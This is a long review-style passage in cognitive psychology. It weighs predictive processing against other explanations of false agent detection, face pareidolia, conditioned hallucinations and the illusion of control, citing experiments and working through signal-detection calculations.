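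This counts against HADD, which should produce more false agents when the input is ambiguous. Andersen's model does not predict it either, since its ideal observer becomes cautious in noise only when agents seem improbable. A simpler explanation is that people keep a fixed standard for what counts as a walker. If they say "yes" to anything more than one standard deviation above the average scrambled figure, they recognize 98% of the walkers at a d′ of 3 and 50% at a d′ of 1. Their false alarm rate stays at 16%, and c rises from −0.5 to 0.5. Expectation may also lower or raise this standard modestly. Together, the fixed standard and these shifts would produce both the general drift towards "no" and the difference between the groups.

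The effect of expectation also disappeared among the 26 people who guessed the purpose of the walker experiment before the halfway point. Among them, the groups differed in c by only 0.08, compared with 0.52 among the other participants. The researchers concluded that compliance with the experimenter's wishes was less likely to explain the effect, because the people who knew what the experimenter wanted did not answer accordingly. They added that explicit information may influence people only when they believe it. A Bayesian observer should ignore a percentage they know to be false, but so would a participant who uses the percentage only to decide how to answer, so the result does not show that expectation changed what the others saw. The comparison was exploratory, and this study, unlike the two others on expectation, had no preregistered plan.

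Supernatural belief alone did not predict whether people leaned towards answering "yes". A more complicated analysis suggested that belief mattered at the two highest noise levels, but separate tests at those levels found no significant effect. The voice experiment found no relationship either, although few of its participants were strong believers. Andersen's theory can accommodate these results, because believing in ghosts need not make people more likely to expect an ordinary walking person in a laboratory animation, and the instructions may have replaced whatever expectations people brought with them.

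### Does threat add anything?

HADD's supporters expect people in danger to detect more agents. Under Andersen's model, fear makes no difference unless it also changes how probable an agent seems.

Maij and colleagues ran six experiments with 233 people to test whether threat makes people more likely to perceive agents or intentions. They tried to frighten participants with pictures of snakes, guns and knives, with threatening classical music, or with a walk through a dark basement in virtual reality. Participants had to detect a walker among moving dots or a voice in white noise, or judge whether moving shapes were acting on purpose. Threat did not significantly shift answers in that direction in any experiment. In the five that used walkers or voices, people leaned towards answering that nobody was there, whereas a "hyperactive" detector would be expected to produce the opposite bias.

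Some of these tests were weak. In one, the threatening pictures made people no more anxious than the comparison pictures, which included a dirty toilet and a cockroach. The basement did make people more anxious, with ratings averaging 2.8 against 1.8 on a five-point scale, but the voices they had to detect were Dutch number words in white noise, unrelated to the basement. Missing a voice also had no consequences for the participants. An inherited bias should appear anyway, but a bias that people adjust to the consequences of each error would not.

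In *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) used the expected beings as the source of threat. Participants spent five minutes in a dark, foggy virtual forest that again contained no beings. Both groups heard the same thing about how many beings to expect, but one group heard that they were hostile and the other that they were neutral. Among the 199 people in the final analysis, those who expected hostile beings reported 4.89 on average and those who expected neutral ones reported 3.08, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.060).

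Threat may still have an effect. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter, but they observed a difference of about 0.27, and their data could not rule out one larger than 0.15. Expectation had a much larger effect in the noisy voice recordings, where the researchers estimated a difference of 1.9 standard deviations between the groups, although the two experiments measured different things.

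More anxious participants also detected more beings (r = 0.24). But they rated their anxiety after leaving the forest, so hearing a "being" may have made them anxious. Even a clear effect of hostility would not have ruled out predictive processing, because a person may expect a hostile being to follow them and a neutral one to keep its distance. That would raise the prior for a being close behind them without changing the number of beings in the forest.

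Maij and colleagues cite other studies that found effects of threat. In one, threatening pictures increased false alarms for speech among people prone to anxiety, and in another, fearful music made people more likely to mistake a rope for a snake. They also cite *Priming with Religion and Supernatural Agency Enhances the Perception of Intentionality* (2014) as evidence that people attribute more intention to threatening natural events, such as volcanic eruptions, than to sunsets. This concerns how people explain an event they have seen clearly, not whether they see an agent. Szymanek and colleagues count a set of unpublished studies, described in Van Elk's *What's hidden in my filedrawer and what's in yours?* (2021), among those that found more agent detection under threat. They note that in both cases the threat was again separate from the detection task. The evidence as a whole is consistent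 with a modest effect of threat, perhaps mainly in anxious people, but not with a detector that responds to the slightest threat.

### Seeing or merely saying

The theory is about perception, but the experiments on expectation measured answers, and a shift in c cannot show whether perception changed. Suppose the evidence from an empty animation averages 0 and the evidence from one with a walker averages 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. An observer who says "yes" when the evidence exceeds 0.5 has 31% false alarms and 69% hits. Expecting a walker might add 0.5 to the evidence on every trial, so that the dots look more like a person, or it might lower the threshold to 0 without changing how the dots look. In both cases, false alarms rise to 50%, hits rise to 84%, c falls to −0.5 and d′ remains 1.

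Adding noise does not settle the matter either. In the voice experiment, Szymanek and colleagues thought it unlikely that participants were just complying with the instructions, because expectation had more influence in the noisy recordings. But people trying to answer sensibly also have most reason to rely on the instruction when they have no idea what they heard. Hypothetical listeners could match all four rates in the noisy recordings to within a percentage point if they guessed on a quarter of those recordings, saying "yes" as often as the instruction suggests. On the rest, they would hear 73% of the real voices and falsely hear one in 2% of the empty recordings, whatever the researchers told them. Three adjustable numbers can easily fit four results, so this is not evidence that people guessed, but it shows that expectation may not have changed what they heard. Szymanek and colleagues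 acknowledge the same possibility for the walkers at the highest noise level and recommend adding a group that knows the true proportion.

In *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016), Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed experiments said to show that beliefs, wishes or emotions change what people see. They argued that most of the experiments did not separate perception from judgement, or did not rule out that participants were trying to give the expected answer. In one example, people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper. When other researchers told the wearers that the backpack held equipment for monitoring their muscles, the effect disappeared. The load was the same, so the higher estimates probably came from participants' guesses about why they had been asked to wear the backpack.

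Firestone and Scholl accept that the visual system uses assumptions, for example when it interprets shading as if light came from above. They regard these assumptions as part of how vision works, not as an influence of what the person believes. Evidence for them would support the predictive processing claim that vision is a form of inference, but not the further claim that hearing a rumour about a ghost can make someone see one.

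In their own descriptions, only three participants in the forest with hostile or neutral beings reported actually seeing a being, and most detections depended on sounds. Some participants realized that they had heard the footsteps of their own virtual body and mistaken them for someone else's. People who expected hostile beings imagined "predatory animals" or something like the horror character Slenderman, while some in the neutral group imagined forest fairies. Expectation clearly influenced what they imagined, but they wrote the descriptions afterwards, and people can imagine a being without seeing it.

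In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the right fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, was more active when people reported seeing a face in pure noise than when they did not. This makes it less likely that they were pressing buttons at random. But imagining a face can also activate the region, so we can't tell from this result whether the activity caused the reports or came from people searching the noise for eyes and a mouth.

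### Hearing tones after a light

In *Pavlovian Conditioning–Induced Hallucinations Result from Overweighting of Perceptual Priors*, Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) led people to expect a faint tone, without telling them to, by repeatedly pairing it with a checkerboard pattern. They later presented the pattern without the tone more and more often. Participants pressed a button to report whether they had heard a tone, holding it down longer the more confident they were. They sometimes reported a tone when there was none, and the researchers called these reports conditioned hallucinations.

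The study compared four groups of about 15 people: psychotic patients who heard voices, psychotic patients who did not, healthy people who heard voices every day, and healthy people who did not. Both groups of voice-hearers reported hearing a tone when none was played more often than the other groups, and with more confidence. In a computational model of the participants' learning, the voice-hearers gave more weight to their prior expectations. Since healthy voice-hearers showed the effect and patients who heard no voices showed it much less, hearing false tones seems to be related to hallucinating rather than to being ill.

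Confidence counts against the idea that people were only guessing, because someone who guesses should not feel sure. But it cannot show whether expectations changed what people experienced or how they decided. Consider an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 whose confidence is the posterior probability that a tone was there. With a prior of 0.5, this observer's false alarms have an average confidence of about 64%. Raising the prior to 0.75 raises this to about 72%, even though the sensory evidence is the same. In the voice experiment, the researchers also collected confidence ratings but compared the groups only on correct answers. The group told 75% was less confident when it correctly reported that there was no voice, which also fits both interpretations.

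The connection with everyday hallucinations is better evidence that experience changes. Kafadar and colleagues (2022), in *Conditioned Hallucinations and Prior Overweighting Are State-Sensitive Markers of Hallucination Susceptibility*, gave the same task to 249 people who hallucinated and 209 who did not. The more often people had hallucinated recently, the more absent tones they reported, and this was a stronger relationship than the one with how often they had hallucinated at their worst. A lasting habit of saying "yes" would not obviously vary with recent symptoms. However, hearing voices often during a particular period might also make people readier to report any doubtful sound, so the result makes a perceptual effect more likely but does not prove one.

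Two more tests would help distinguish hearing something false from merely being readier to say "yes". Researchers could ask participants which word they heard, since someone who truly hears a false voice should often be able to name one. They could also pay people for correct answers and vary the payments. Someone who is only readier to say "yes" should say it less often when false alarms cost them more money, while someone who hears a tone has less reason to doubt it.

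### Pareidolia without an expectation

Even if expectation can change what people see in noise, it may not explain why people see a face on a power socket in good light when they were not looking for one. *Human-Like Face Pareidolia Emerges in Deep Neural Networks Optimized for Face and Object Recognition* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) tested whether the illusion could come from learning to recognize things. It used artificial neural networks that pass an image through a series of layers, each of which responds to more complex features than the one before. During training, the connections between layers change until the network gives the right answers. Information moved only from image to answer, so no layer sent predictions back to an earlier one.

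Gupta and Dobs trained neural networks on different combinations of tasks, such as identifying individual faces and categorizing objects, and compared the networks' responses to illusory faces, real faces and ordinary objects with recordings of human brain activity. Networks that had learned to categorize objects matched the brain recordings better than those that had not. Only a network trained both to identify faces and to categorize objects relied, as people do, on face-like features such as the "eyes" when it classified an illusory face as a face.

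The study shows that a system can develop a humanlike form of pareidolia without being told to expect faces and without correcting predictions while processing an image. It does not show that the human brain works without predictions, because two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. But it weakens any argument that uses pareidolia as evidence that levels of the brain exchange predictions and prediction errors.

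The timing of brain activity also suggests that the error is fast and based on the image. In *Rapid and Dynamic Processing of Face Pareidolia in the Human Brain*, Wardle and colleagues (2020) recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces while people looked at pictures. At first, illusory faces produced activity more like that for real faces than similar ordinary objects did. Within about 250 milliseconds, the brain was responding to illusory faces as it did to objects. This fits a broad face detector whose mistakes other processes soon correct. Predictive processing could also explain it as an early guess of "face" that later evidence overrules. But neither account explains why the driver who sees a grin on a car can go on seeing it after the first quarter of a second.

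Supporters of predictive processing can correctly reply that training itself builds in a prior. A network that learns to estimate probabilities also learns how common faces are in its training images. The more common they are, the more readily it will classify an ambiguous image as a face, like the person who expected a friend and saw a face in the shadow. The network has no expectation about the next image, but it has a starting bias. A brain that has spent years among faces could have acquired one in the same way.

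The starting bias in this defence does not rise when someone hears that a friend is hiding in the room, so it cannot be the prior that the instructions changed in the forest, voice and walker experiments. If both are called priors, almost any effect of learning would count as one. Gupta and Dobs also found that the networks' behaviour depended on which tasks they had learned, which suggests that the features a network learns to use matter as well as the proportion of faces it has seen. Training networks on the same tasks with different proportions of faces would test the defence. If the proportion acts as a prior, networks trained on a smaller proportion of faces should find fewer faces in power sockets.

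## What makes people overestimate their control?

People may claim control over a chance event because they started with a strong prior for being in control, learned a false link between their actions and the outcome, or noticed a real but accidental match between the two. These explanations often predict the same judgement, so the most useful experiments are ones where their predictions differ.

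### Who moved the dot?

Yon and colleagues proposed that people notice accidental correlations, and tested this idea on 48 people. Each participant moved a hand in a circle, out of sight, while a dot circled on a screen for two seconds. The dot followed the hand on half of the 300 trials, and on the rest the computer replayed a movement from an earlier trial. After each trial, participants said whether they had controlled the dot.

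Participants claimed control on 88% of the trials in which they had it and on 36% of those in which they did not. The researchers report an average sensitivity (d′) of 1.24 and an average response bias (c) of −0.71. The negative bias means that participants leaned towards claiming control. The standard formulas give about 1.5 and −0.4 for these rates, which suggests that the researchers used a variant, but the bias is still towards claiming control.

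Everyone made a similar movement, so a replayed dot sometimes matched the participant's hand closely by chance, and false claims of control were much more common when it did. The researchers measured the match on each trial as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, and fitted a curve to each participant's answers. For someone with the average curve, the probability of claiming control was 11% at a correlation of 0.8, 46% at 0.9 and 69% at 0.95.

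The researchers then compared two models of the decision. In both, evidence builds up in noisy steps until it reaches one of two boundaries, "control" or "no control", and a higher correlation pushes it towards "control". The "grandiose" model adds a head start towards "control", which represents a belief in one's own influence regardless of the evidence. False-alarm rates simulated from the simpler model explained 66.5% of the differences in c between participants, and adding those from the grandiose model raised this only to 66.9%. Participants who gave the correlation more weight also leaned more towards claiming control, so there was little left for a head start to explain.

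This evidence has two weaknesses. Answers simulated from the fitted curves had an average c of only −0.22, less than a third of the observed lean. The researchers also fitted the curves to the participants' own answers, so the curves contain any bias in those answers. A strong prior for control would shift a person's whole curve, and then a lower correlation would be enough for them to judge that they had control, but nobody knows where an unbiased person's curve would lie.

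A calculation nevertheless supports their conclusion. The measure c assumes that evidence varies equally on both kinds of trial, but a dot that follows the hand always matches it, while replayed dots match to varying degrees. Suppose the evidence for control averages 2, with a standard deviation of 1, when the dot follows the hand, and averages 0, with a standard deviation of 2, when it does not. An observer with a prior of 0.5 would make the fewest errors by claiming control whenever the evidence exceeds 0.76. This observer claims control on 89% of the controlled trials and 35% of the others, almost the same rates as the participants. Two adjustable numbers can easily fit two rates, but the example shows that an observer can make many false claims of control without an inflated belief in it.

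The experiment therefore weakens the argument that people need a strong prior to perceive control they do not have, but it does not show that priors have no effect. The researchers told participants, truthfully, that half of the trials were controlled, so anyone who believed them had a prior of 0.5. Telling one group 75% and another 25%, as in the experiment on voices in a forest, would show how different priors affect perceived control. Yon and colleagues also acknowledge that accidental correlations may not explain people's confidence before they see any outcome, as when they bet on a card.

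### Underestimating high control

In *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) argue that people estimate their control imperfectly, and that earlier researchers noticed only the overestimates because they mostly studied situations with little or no control, where almost any mistake is an overestimate. In three studies by Gino and colleagues, people who had a great deal of control underestimated it. The clicking player with a prior of 50% makes both errors.

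Don Moore states on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors describe the data behind their joint papers, that Gino handled all the data files for this paper. He never had the raw data for any of the three studies and is not sure whether the data needed to reproduce the results are available. Their co-author Zachariah Sharek gave no information. Moore also reports a preregistered direct replication of the second study, which largely reproduced the original results, so the replication is better evidence than the original paper. The finance students who steered a share price also gave estimates that leaned towards 50%.

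The simple prior also predicts that, after 20 clicks, a player whose clicks never work will report 17% control and a player whose clicks always work will report 83%. It is hard to believe that anyone who had seen a button work 20 times in a row would report only 83%. If people judge complete control accurately, the model is wrong as it stands.

Supporters could repair the model by adding the hypothesis that the button works every time. If the player gives this hypothesis a prior of 10% and the original model the other 90%, 20 successes in 20 clicks raise the estimate to almost 100%. But the player should also consider that the button may never work, and then 20 failures would lower the estimate to almost 0%. To explain why people judge complete control accurately but overestimate their control when they have none, a theorist would have to assume that people think of a button that always works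 more readily than one that never does. Most experiments on the illusion do not test this, because the outcome occurs often whatever the participant does.

### When people expect the outcome anyway

If three in ten patients recover after taking a new medicine, most people will think it useless for flu but impressive for cancer, because they know that nearly everyone recovers from flu without treatment and few people recover from cancer without it. *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* (Blanco and Matute, 2019) uses this example to argue that expectations about how often an outcome occurs on its own should affect illusions of causality.

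They tested the idea with an invented story about aliens, so that participants would have few prior expectations. Participants decided whether to spray each of 50 alien eggs with a chemical that might cause a mutation, but actually had no effect. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. Beforehand, some participants had seen 20 unsprayed eggs, which showed them how common the mutation was. In the first experiment, with 65 people, 70% of the eggs mutated both in this preview and in the main task. In the second, with 130 people, 30% did.

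The table compares the ratings with the predictions of the simple prior, which treats each rate as if the person had already seen 5 mutations in 10 eggs. The predictions assume that every participant sprays 30 of the 50 eggs, and that those who saw the preview count it as further evidence about unsprayed eggs.

| Mutation rate | Preview | Average rating | Predicted difference between sprayed and unsprayed eggs |
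|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | No | 51 | +1.7 points |
| 70% | Yes | 33 | −1.0 points |
| 30% | No | 24 | −1.7 points |
| 30% | Yes | 32 | +1.0 points |

The prior predicts the direction of both effects. Participants who had learned to expect many mutations gave lower ratings, and those who had learned to expect few gave higher ones. However, the prior predicts shifts of less than 3 points, while the ratings shifted by 18 and 8. The rating scale also has no negative values, so someone who thought spraying prevented mutations could only answer 0.

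Associative learning explains only the first experiment. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a participant who sees many mutations without the chemical links them to the situation itself, and so learns only a weak link between the chemical and mutation. When 30% of the previewed eggs mutate, the participant still forms a link of about 0.3 to the situation. That should also weaken the link to the chemical, but ratings rose instead. This is the clearest disagreement between the predictions of a prior and those of associative learning in any of the experiments on control, although the rise was only just significant (p = 0.044).

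Blanco and Matute prefer the explanation that people give more weight to coincidences between rare events. Suppose a working chemical would make 90% of eggs mutate. A mutation after spraying is then 3 times as probable if the chemical works as if it does not when the usual rate is 30%, but only 1.3 times as probable when the usual rate is 70%. An ideal learner would also count the sprayed eggs that did not mutate and would soon conclude that the chemical was not this powerful. Extra weight on coincidences can therefore explain why the ratings changed, but a fully rational calculation would not leave them so high. Blanco and Matute also tried to measure the weights by asking participants whether each kind of result was evidence or chance, but the answers were inconclusive.

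Participants' estimates of the two mutation rates were surprisingly accurate. In the first experiment, participants who saw no preview estimated that 52 of 100 sprayed eggs would mutate, compared with 60 of 100 unsprayed ones, yet gave the chemical an average rating of 51. If they had based the rating on the difference between their own estimates, it would have been close to zero. The error seems to arise when people judge cause from what they have seen, and neither a prior about the two rates nor an accidental correlation explains it. Blanco and Matute caution that the rating may have influenced the estimates, because they asked for the rating first.

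### Measuring a prior about one's own success

*A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* (Granwald, Dayan and colleagues, 2025) used two games to measure how strongly 279 people expected their actions to succeed. In one, the player is a bar worker who meets a robber while walking home with the night's tips and can hand over the money or fight. In the other, the player runs a factory and can let a machine break down or pay for a repair that may fail.

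Doing nothing always brings the loss, so the probability that acting succeeds equals the player's degree of control. Suppose the tips are worth 100 points and fighting costs 45. Fighting is worthwhile only if the player thinks the chance of winning is above 45%. By varying the amounts, the researchers could infer what chance each player assumed. The chance of success was hidden and differed for each robber or machine, and players met each one four to eight times, so their first choices depended mostly on what they already believed.

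A Bayesian model that gave each player the same prior in both games fitted the choices better than one with a separate prior for each game. The average of a player's prior was fairly stable between two parts of the first session (an agreement of 0.69, where 1 is perfect) and about two weeks later (0.75 among the 101 people who returned). The prior therefore behaves like a lasting characteristic of the person, not a number that researchers adjust for each experiment.

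The study gives the prior-based explanation some of the independent support it needs, but the researchers did not test whether people with higher priors have stronger illusions of control. Stable differences between people also do not show that the average person expects too much control. Granwald and colleagues add that their data cannot distinguish a shared prior from a shared starting estimate and learning rate, so an associative learner that began with some confidence in its actions might make similar choices. In the first part of the factory game, the best-fitting model was one in which players did not learn at all.

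### Feeling in control after success

According to the comparator model, people feel that they caused an event when it matches what their brain predicted from the command to move. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, tested this against a simpler idea, that people feel in control when they get what they wanted. What people predict and what they want normally match, because they move in ways they expect to work, so the researchers used false feedback to separate the two.

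Participants moved a pen quickly across a tablet to hit a target on a screen, without seeing their arm or the cursor. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but the colour was sometimes wrong. If feeling in control depends on prediction, people who miss and see green should feel less control than people who miss and see red, because a bad movement should lead the brain to predict a miss. If it depends on reaching the goal, green should always make people feel more in control than red.

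The two experiments had only 16 participants each, but every participant completed 480 trials and rated their control after some of them. The ratings varied with the colour whether or not the movement had been good. This supports the suggestion that comparing a result with a goal is enough to produce an illusion of control, as when a dice player throws the six they wanted.

The researchers conclude that predictions are unnecessary, but results from their second experiment suggest that predictions may contribute a little. For misses within 40 pixels of the target, the estimated effect of a match between movement and feedback was 0.6, indistinguishable from zero. For misses of 80 to 120 pixels, it was 6.9, compared with 19.2 for the effect of seeing green. People may use predictions more when their errors are large enough to notice. But in a separate test, the distance of a miss from the target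 had no additional effect on the ratings, and the researchers do not know which errors participants noticed.

This result is a problem for explanations that depend on predictions from motor commands, but less so for active inference, in which the goal is a prediction and seeing green fulfils it whatever the hand did. Schreiner and colleagues also could not rule out a self-serving bias, in which people take credit for good outcomes, because the outcome participants wanted was always the good one.

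*Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 103 people made choices alongside a partner who was really a computer program. Only one of the two controlled whether both won or lost, and control switched between them every 20 to 30 trials. When asked at intervals who had caused the result, participants were right 59.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were about 24 percentage points more likely to name themselves after a win than after a loss.

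The best of 31 models combined Bayes' rule with a bias towards oneself after wins and away from oneself after losses. Participants with a stronger bias after wins claimed control more often when their partner had it (r = 0.39). A fixed prior for being in control does not explain why the bias changes with the outcome, because if the evidence favours neither player, someone with a prior of 0.6 should put the probability that they caused the result at 60% whether they win or lose.

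A bias improved the model here but not in the dot experiment. The tasks may explain the difference, because Yon and colleagues deliberately prevented success from influencing the answers. They discarded any trial in which the dot left its ring and repeated it later. The two findings are consistent if people's bias comes from getting good results and not from a general belief in their own power.

Participants with a stronger bias also made better choices later in the periods when they had control (r = 0.26). Kim and colleagues suggest that the bias helped them recognize sooner that control had returned.

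### Denying control at the Ouija board

People can also fail to notice control that they have. Ouija board users rest their hands on a small pointer, which moves around the alphabet and spells out answers. Many believe that a spirit moves it. *Predictive minds in Ouija board sessions* (Andersen, Nielbo and colleagues, 2018) tracked the eye movements of 40 people at a Ouija conference as they used the board in pairs. The study counted a participant as predicting a letter if they looked at it before the pointer arrived.

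Participants were 38% less likely to predict each letter when they used the board normally than when they deliberately spelled "Baltimore". The difference was 21% when the researchers counted only meaningful answers, such as "Henry" in reply to a question about a first name. But at least one member of a pair looked ahead in meaningful answers about as often as a single person did when spelling on purpose. Predictions improved as a word went on, because fewer words fitted the letters already spelled. Andersen and colleagues suggest that the first letters are more or less random and that the pair then completes a word together, without either person feeling responsible for it.

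They think the result supports the view that people feel less control over events they cannot predict. But people who spell "Baltimore" intend each letter as well as predicting it, whereas somebody waiting for a spirit's answer intends no particular letter, so the explanation based on goals predicts the same loss of control. Somebody who expects a spirit to move the pointer may also have no reason to look ahead, so the belief could cause both the lack of prediction and the feeling of lacking control.

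Participants who thought the board could contact spirits more often said that the pointer had moved by itself (r = 0.53) and less often that they had pushed it (r = −0.46). Sceptics tended to say that their partner had pushed it and, to a lesser extent, that they had done so themselves. Bayes' rule can explain this, since a person who considers a spirit a plausible cause has less reason to infer that they moved the pointer. The correlations cannot establish that belief came first, because a striking session may have convinced some users. The study does show that any general prior for being the cause of nearby events can give way to a more specific expectation.

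### Are depressed people more realistic?

In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported that mildly depressed students judged their control more accurately than other students. According to *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, participants chose on each trial whether to press a button, and a light came on in some trials whether or not they pressed it. Non-depressed participants overestimated their control over the light more than depressed participants did. Psychologists called this "depressive realism" and often took it as a sign that healthy people protect their self-esteem with pleasant illusions.

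Even if the effect were reliable, it would not favour that explanation. Matute and colleagues point out that depressed people tend to be more passive, so associative learning predicts a weaker illusion in them because they press less often and see fewer coincidences. Yon and colleagues suggest that depressed people may be less sensitive to weak correlations, and a pessimistic prior about their own success would also lower their ratings. In the study of robbers and factories, however, the prior correlated only weakly with positive mood (r = 0.12 in the first part), and the correlation was no longer significant once the researchers excluded three inattentive participants.

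The pauses between trials may matter too. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes experiments by Rachel Msetfi and colleagues in which people who were not depressed overestimated their control only when the pauses were long and the light came on often. During a pause nobody can press and the light never comes on. If the light comes on in 15 of 20 trials with a press and 15 of 20 without, ΔP is zero. But if a participant counts the pauses as 20 more occasions without a press or a light, the rate without a press falls to 15 in 40 and ΔP becomes 0.375. On this interpretation, the supposed illusion is a reasonable judgment based on the whole session, including the pauses, which the depressed participants ignored.

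Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated the task with 246 online workers and 134 students in a preregistered study. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* describes three versions of the 40-round task. In two, participants had no control and the light came on either a quarter or three quarters of the time. In the third, they had some control. Participants with more depressive symptoms were not more accurate in either sample. Online workers with more symptoms overestimated their control, which the researchers thought might be due to anxiety.

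In Barry's (2022) *New York Times* article *Sadder but Wiser?*, Alloy disputes that this was a direct replication, objecting that the new study repeated only one of the four original experiments, the one with the weakest results, and asked participants for judgements throughout the task instead of only at the end. The researchers also measured depression in advance, so participants' moods could have changed by the day of the task.

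Alloy's most important objection is that the participants without depression showed no illusion of control, so there was none for depression to reduce. The study is still good evidence against the claim that depressed people are more realistic in general, which Alloy also rejects. It is weaker evidence about the particular conditions that produce an illusion in other people. A 2012 review of 75 studies had already found that the overall effect was small and depended on the methods.

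Another experiment, reported in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, did produce the illusion. Both patients and healthy participants judged that they had more control when rewards were frequent, although they had no control. The two groups did not differ, even though the patients had more symptoms of depression. This result and the failed replication make depressive realism weak support for any theory of the illusion.

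### Gamblers and the size of the illusion

Orgaz and colleagues tested whether pathological gamblers misjudge control outside gambling. They asked 49 gamblers in rehabilitation and 51 visitors to their website to act as doctors and decide which of 100 imaginary patients should receive a medicine. About 80% of the patients recovered whether or not they received it. On average, the gamblers rated its effectiveness at 71 out of 100, and the other participants rated it at 57.

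In both groups, people who gave the medicine more often tended to rate it higher (r = 0.42), as associative learning predicts. But the gamblers did not give it significantly more often than the other group (63% of the time, compared with 60%), so they did not see many more coincidences. The gamblers may have a stronger prior that their actions work, or pay less attention to untreated patients. The groups may also have differed in other ways, such as education, which the researchers did not record. The study also does not show whether the illusion led people to gamble or years of gambling strengthened the illusion.

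The ratings are also high enough to test the simple versions of all three explanations. The table gives each version's prediction for someone who treats 60 of the 100 patients, assuming that people report the difference they perceive on the 0-to-100 scale.

| Explanation or group | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Prior of 5 recoveries in 10 for both treated and untreated patients | 2 |
| Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.2 | 1 |
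| Accurate report of accidental differences | 3 |
| Participants who were not diagnosed as gamblers | 57 |
| Gamblers | 71 |

None of the predictions comes close to the participants' ratings. A slower learning rate brings the Rescorla–Wagner rule closer, but if people learn about the medicine and the situation at the same rate, the average link after 100 patients cannot exceed about 0.25. It could be much larger if people learned about the situation far more slowly. A prior could also produce high ratings if it were directly about the medicine's benefit, such as a firm expectation that medicines work. Part of the gap may come from the question, since unsure participants may choose a number near the middle and others may report how often treated patients recovered.

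The next table compares the explanations across the experiments.

| Result | Prior | Associative learning | Accidental correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People claim control when a dot happens to match their hand | Compatible | No clear prediction | Predicted |
| People underestimate high control | Predicted | Predicted early in learning | Not predicted |
| Expecting a frequent outcome lowers the illusion | Right direction, too small | Predicted | No prediction |
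| Expecting a rare outcome raises the illusion | Right direction, too small | Wrong direction | No prediction |
| People claim more control after wins than losses | Not predicted by a fixed prior | Predicted in part | Not predicted |
| People rate a useless medicine above 50 after 100 patients | Far too low | Far too low unless people learn slowly about the situation | Far too low |

The experiment with rare mutations is the best evidence that people overestimate their control because of a prior rather than associative learning. The ratings of the useless medicine are the best evidence that accidental correlations are not enough to explain the error. Researchers could better separate these explanations by measuring each person's prior in the game with the robbers and then giving the same people the medicine task. Keeping the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients exactly equal in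 every block would largely rule out accidental correlations. Having the computer also decide which patients receive the medicine would show everyone the same coincidences. If the prior matters, people with higher priors should still give higher ratings.

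## Do these errors share one cause?

Predictive processing explains seeing faces that aren't there, hearing imagined voices and the illusion of control with one mechanism. If these errors share a cause, people prone to one should be prone to the others, and anything that makes one more common should affect the rest. Researchers have tested the first prediction by giving the same people several tasks and questionnaires, and the second by making people feel that they lack control and checking whether this leads them to see more patterns.

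### Why one mechanism may not produce one trait

Under Bayes' rule, the same person can be easier to fool in one situation than in another. Suppose Anna, who grew up with ghost stories, puts the prior probability of a figure in a dark corridor at 0.5. She also repairs machines and knows that many buttons do nothing, so she puts the probability that an unfamiliar button works at 0.2. Ben's two priors are reversed. Each then sees evidence that is twice as probable if the figure is there as if it is not, and equally strong evidence that the button works. Anna ends up 67% sure of the figure and 33% sure of the button, and Ben the reverse. They reason in the same way, but in a population of Annas and Bens, the people who saw the most figures would have the weakest illusions of control.

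A general proneness to error would require something that carries over between tasks, such as a habit of giving every prior too much weight. There is some evidence of this within perception. *Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* measured how strongly each participant relied on low-level perceptual expectations and on more abstract, cognitive ones. The two correlated at 0.52 in healthy participants, but neither measure concerned the illusion of control.

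A single prior may also carry over from one task to another. *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations* argues that a person's prior about faces should be the same in every task that involves faces, because otherwise people could not apply what they have learned to new situations. An effect found in only one task might come from a strategy that the task encourages. The games with robbers and factories met this standard for belief in one's own success, but we cannot infer a person's prior about faces from their prior about their own success.

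Errors also depend on how reliable the senses are. *Bayesian Models of Individual Differences* describes a model in which people expect slow movement and therefore underestimate speed. The underestimate grows with a stronger prior or less reliable vision, so someone with unusually strong priors and unusually good eyesight could make ordinary errors. To compare people's priors, researchers must therefore measure the reliability of each person's senses separately, which is difficult. In *Temporal stability of Bayesian belief updating in perceptual decision-making*, the balance between prior and evidence was stable enough from one session to the next, but the estimate of how uncertain the evidence seemed to each person was not.

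Unreliable measures hide real relationships:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If two tendencies truly correlate at 0.5 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of only 0.25. A study of 82 people would detect that correlation about six times in ten.

### Eleven measures in 82 people

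In *No common factor for illusory percepts*, Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues (2023) tested 82 healthy adults, with an average age of 24, to see whether several phenomena that predictive processing explains occur in the same people. Four of the tasks used "bistable" images, which don't change but which viewers see in two ways, switching every few seconds. The best known is Rubin's picture, which looks like a vase or like two faces in profile. According to predictive processing, whichever interpretation the brain settles on leaves part of the image unexplained, and the remaining prediction error eventually pushes the brain towards the other one.

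The researchers used 11 measures. They recorded how long each participant's interpretations lasted for each of the four images. Two of the images could be seen either simply or as a more complex illusion, such as circles that appear in a grid of squares, and for these the researchers also measured how much of the time people saw the illusion. The other five measures were two pareidolia tasks and three questionnaires, two on hallucination-like experiences and one on delusional ideas.

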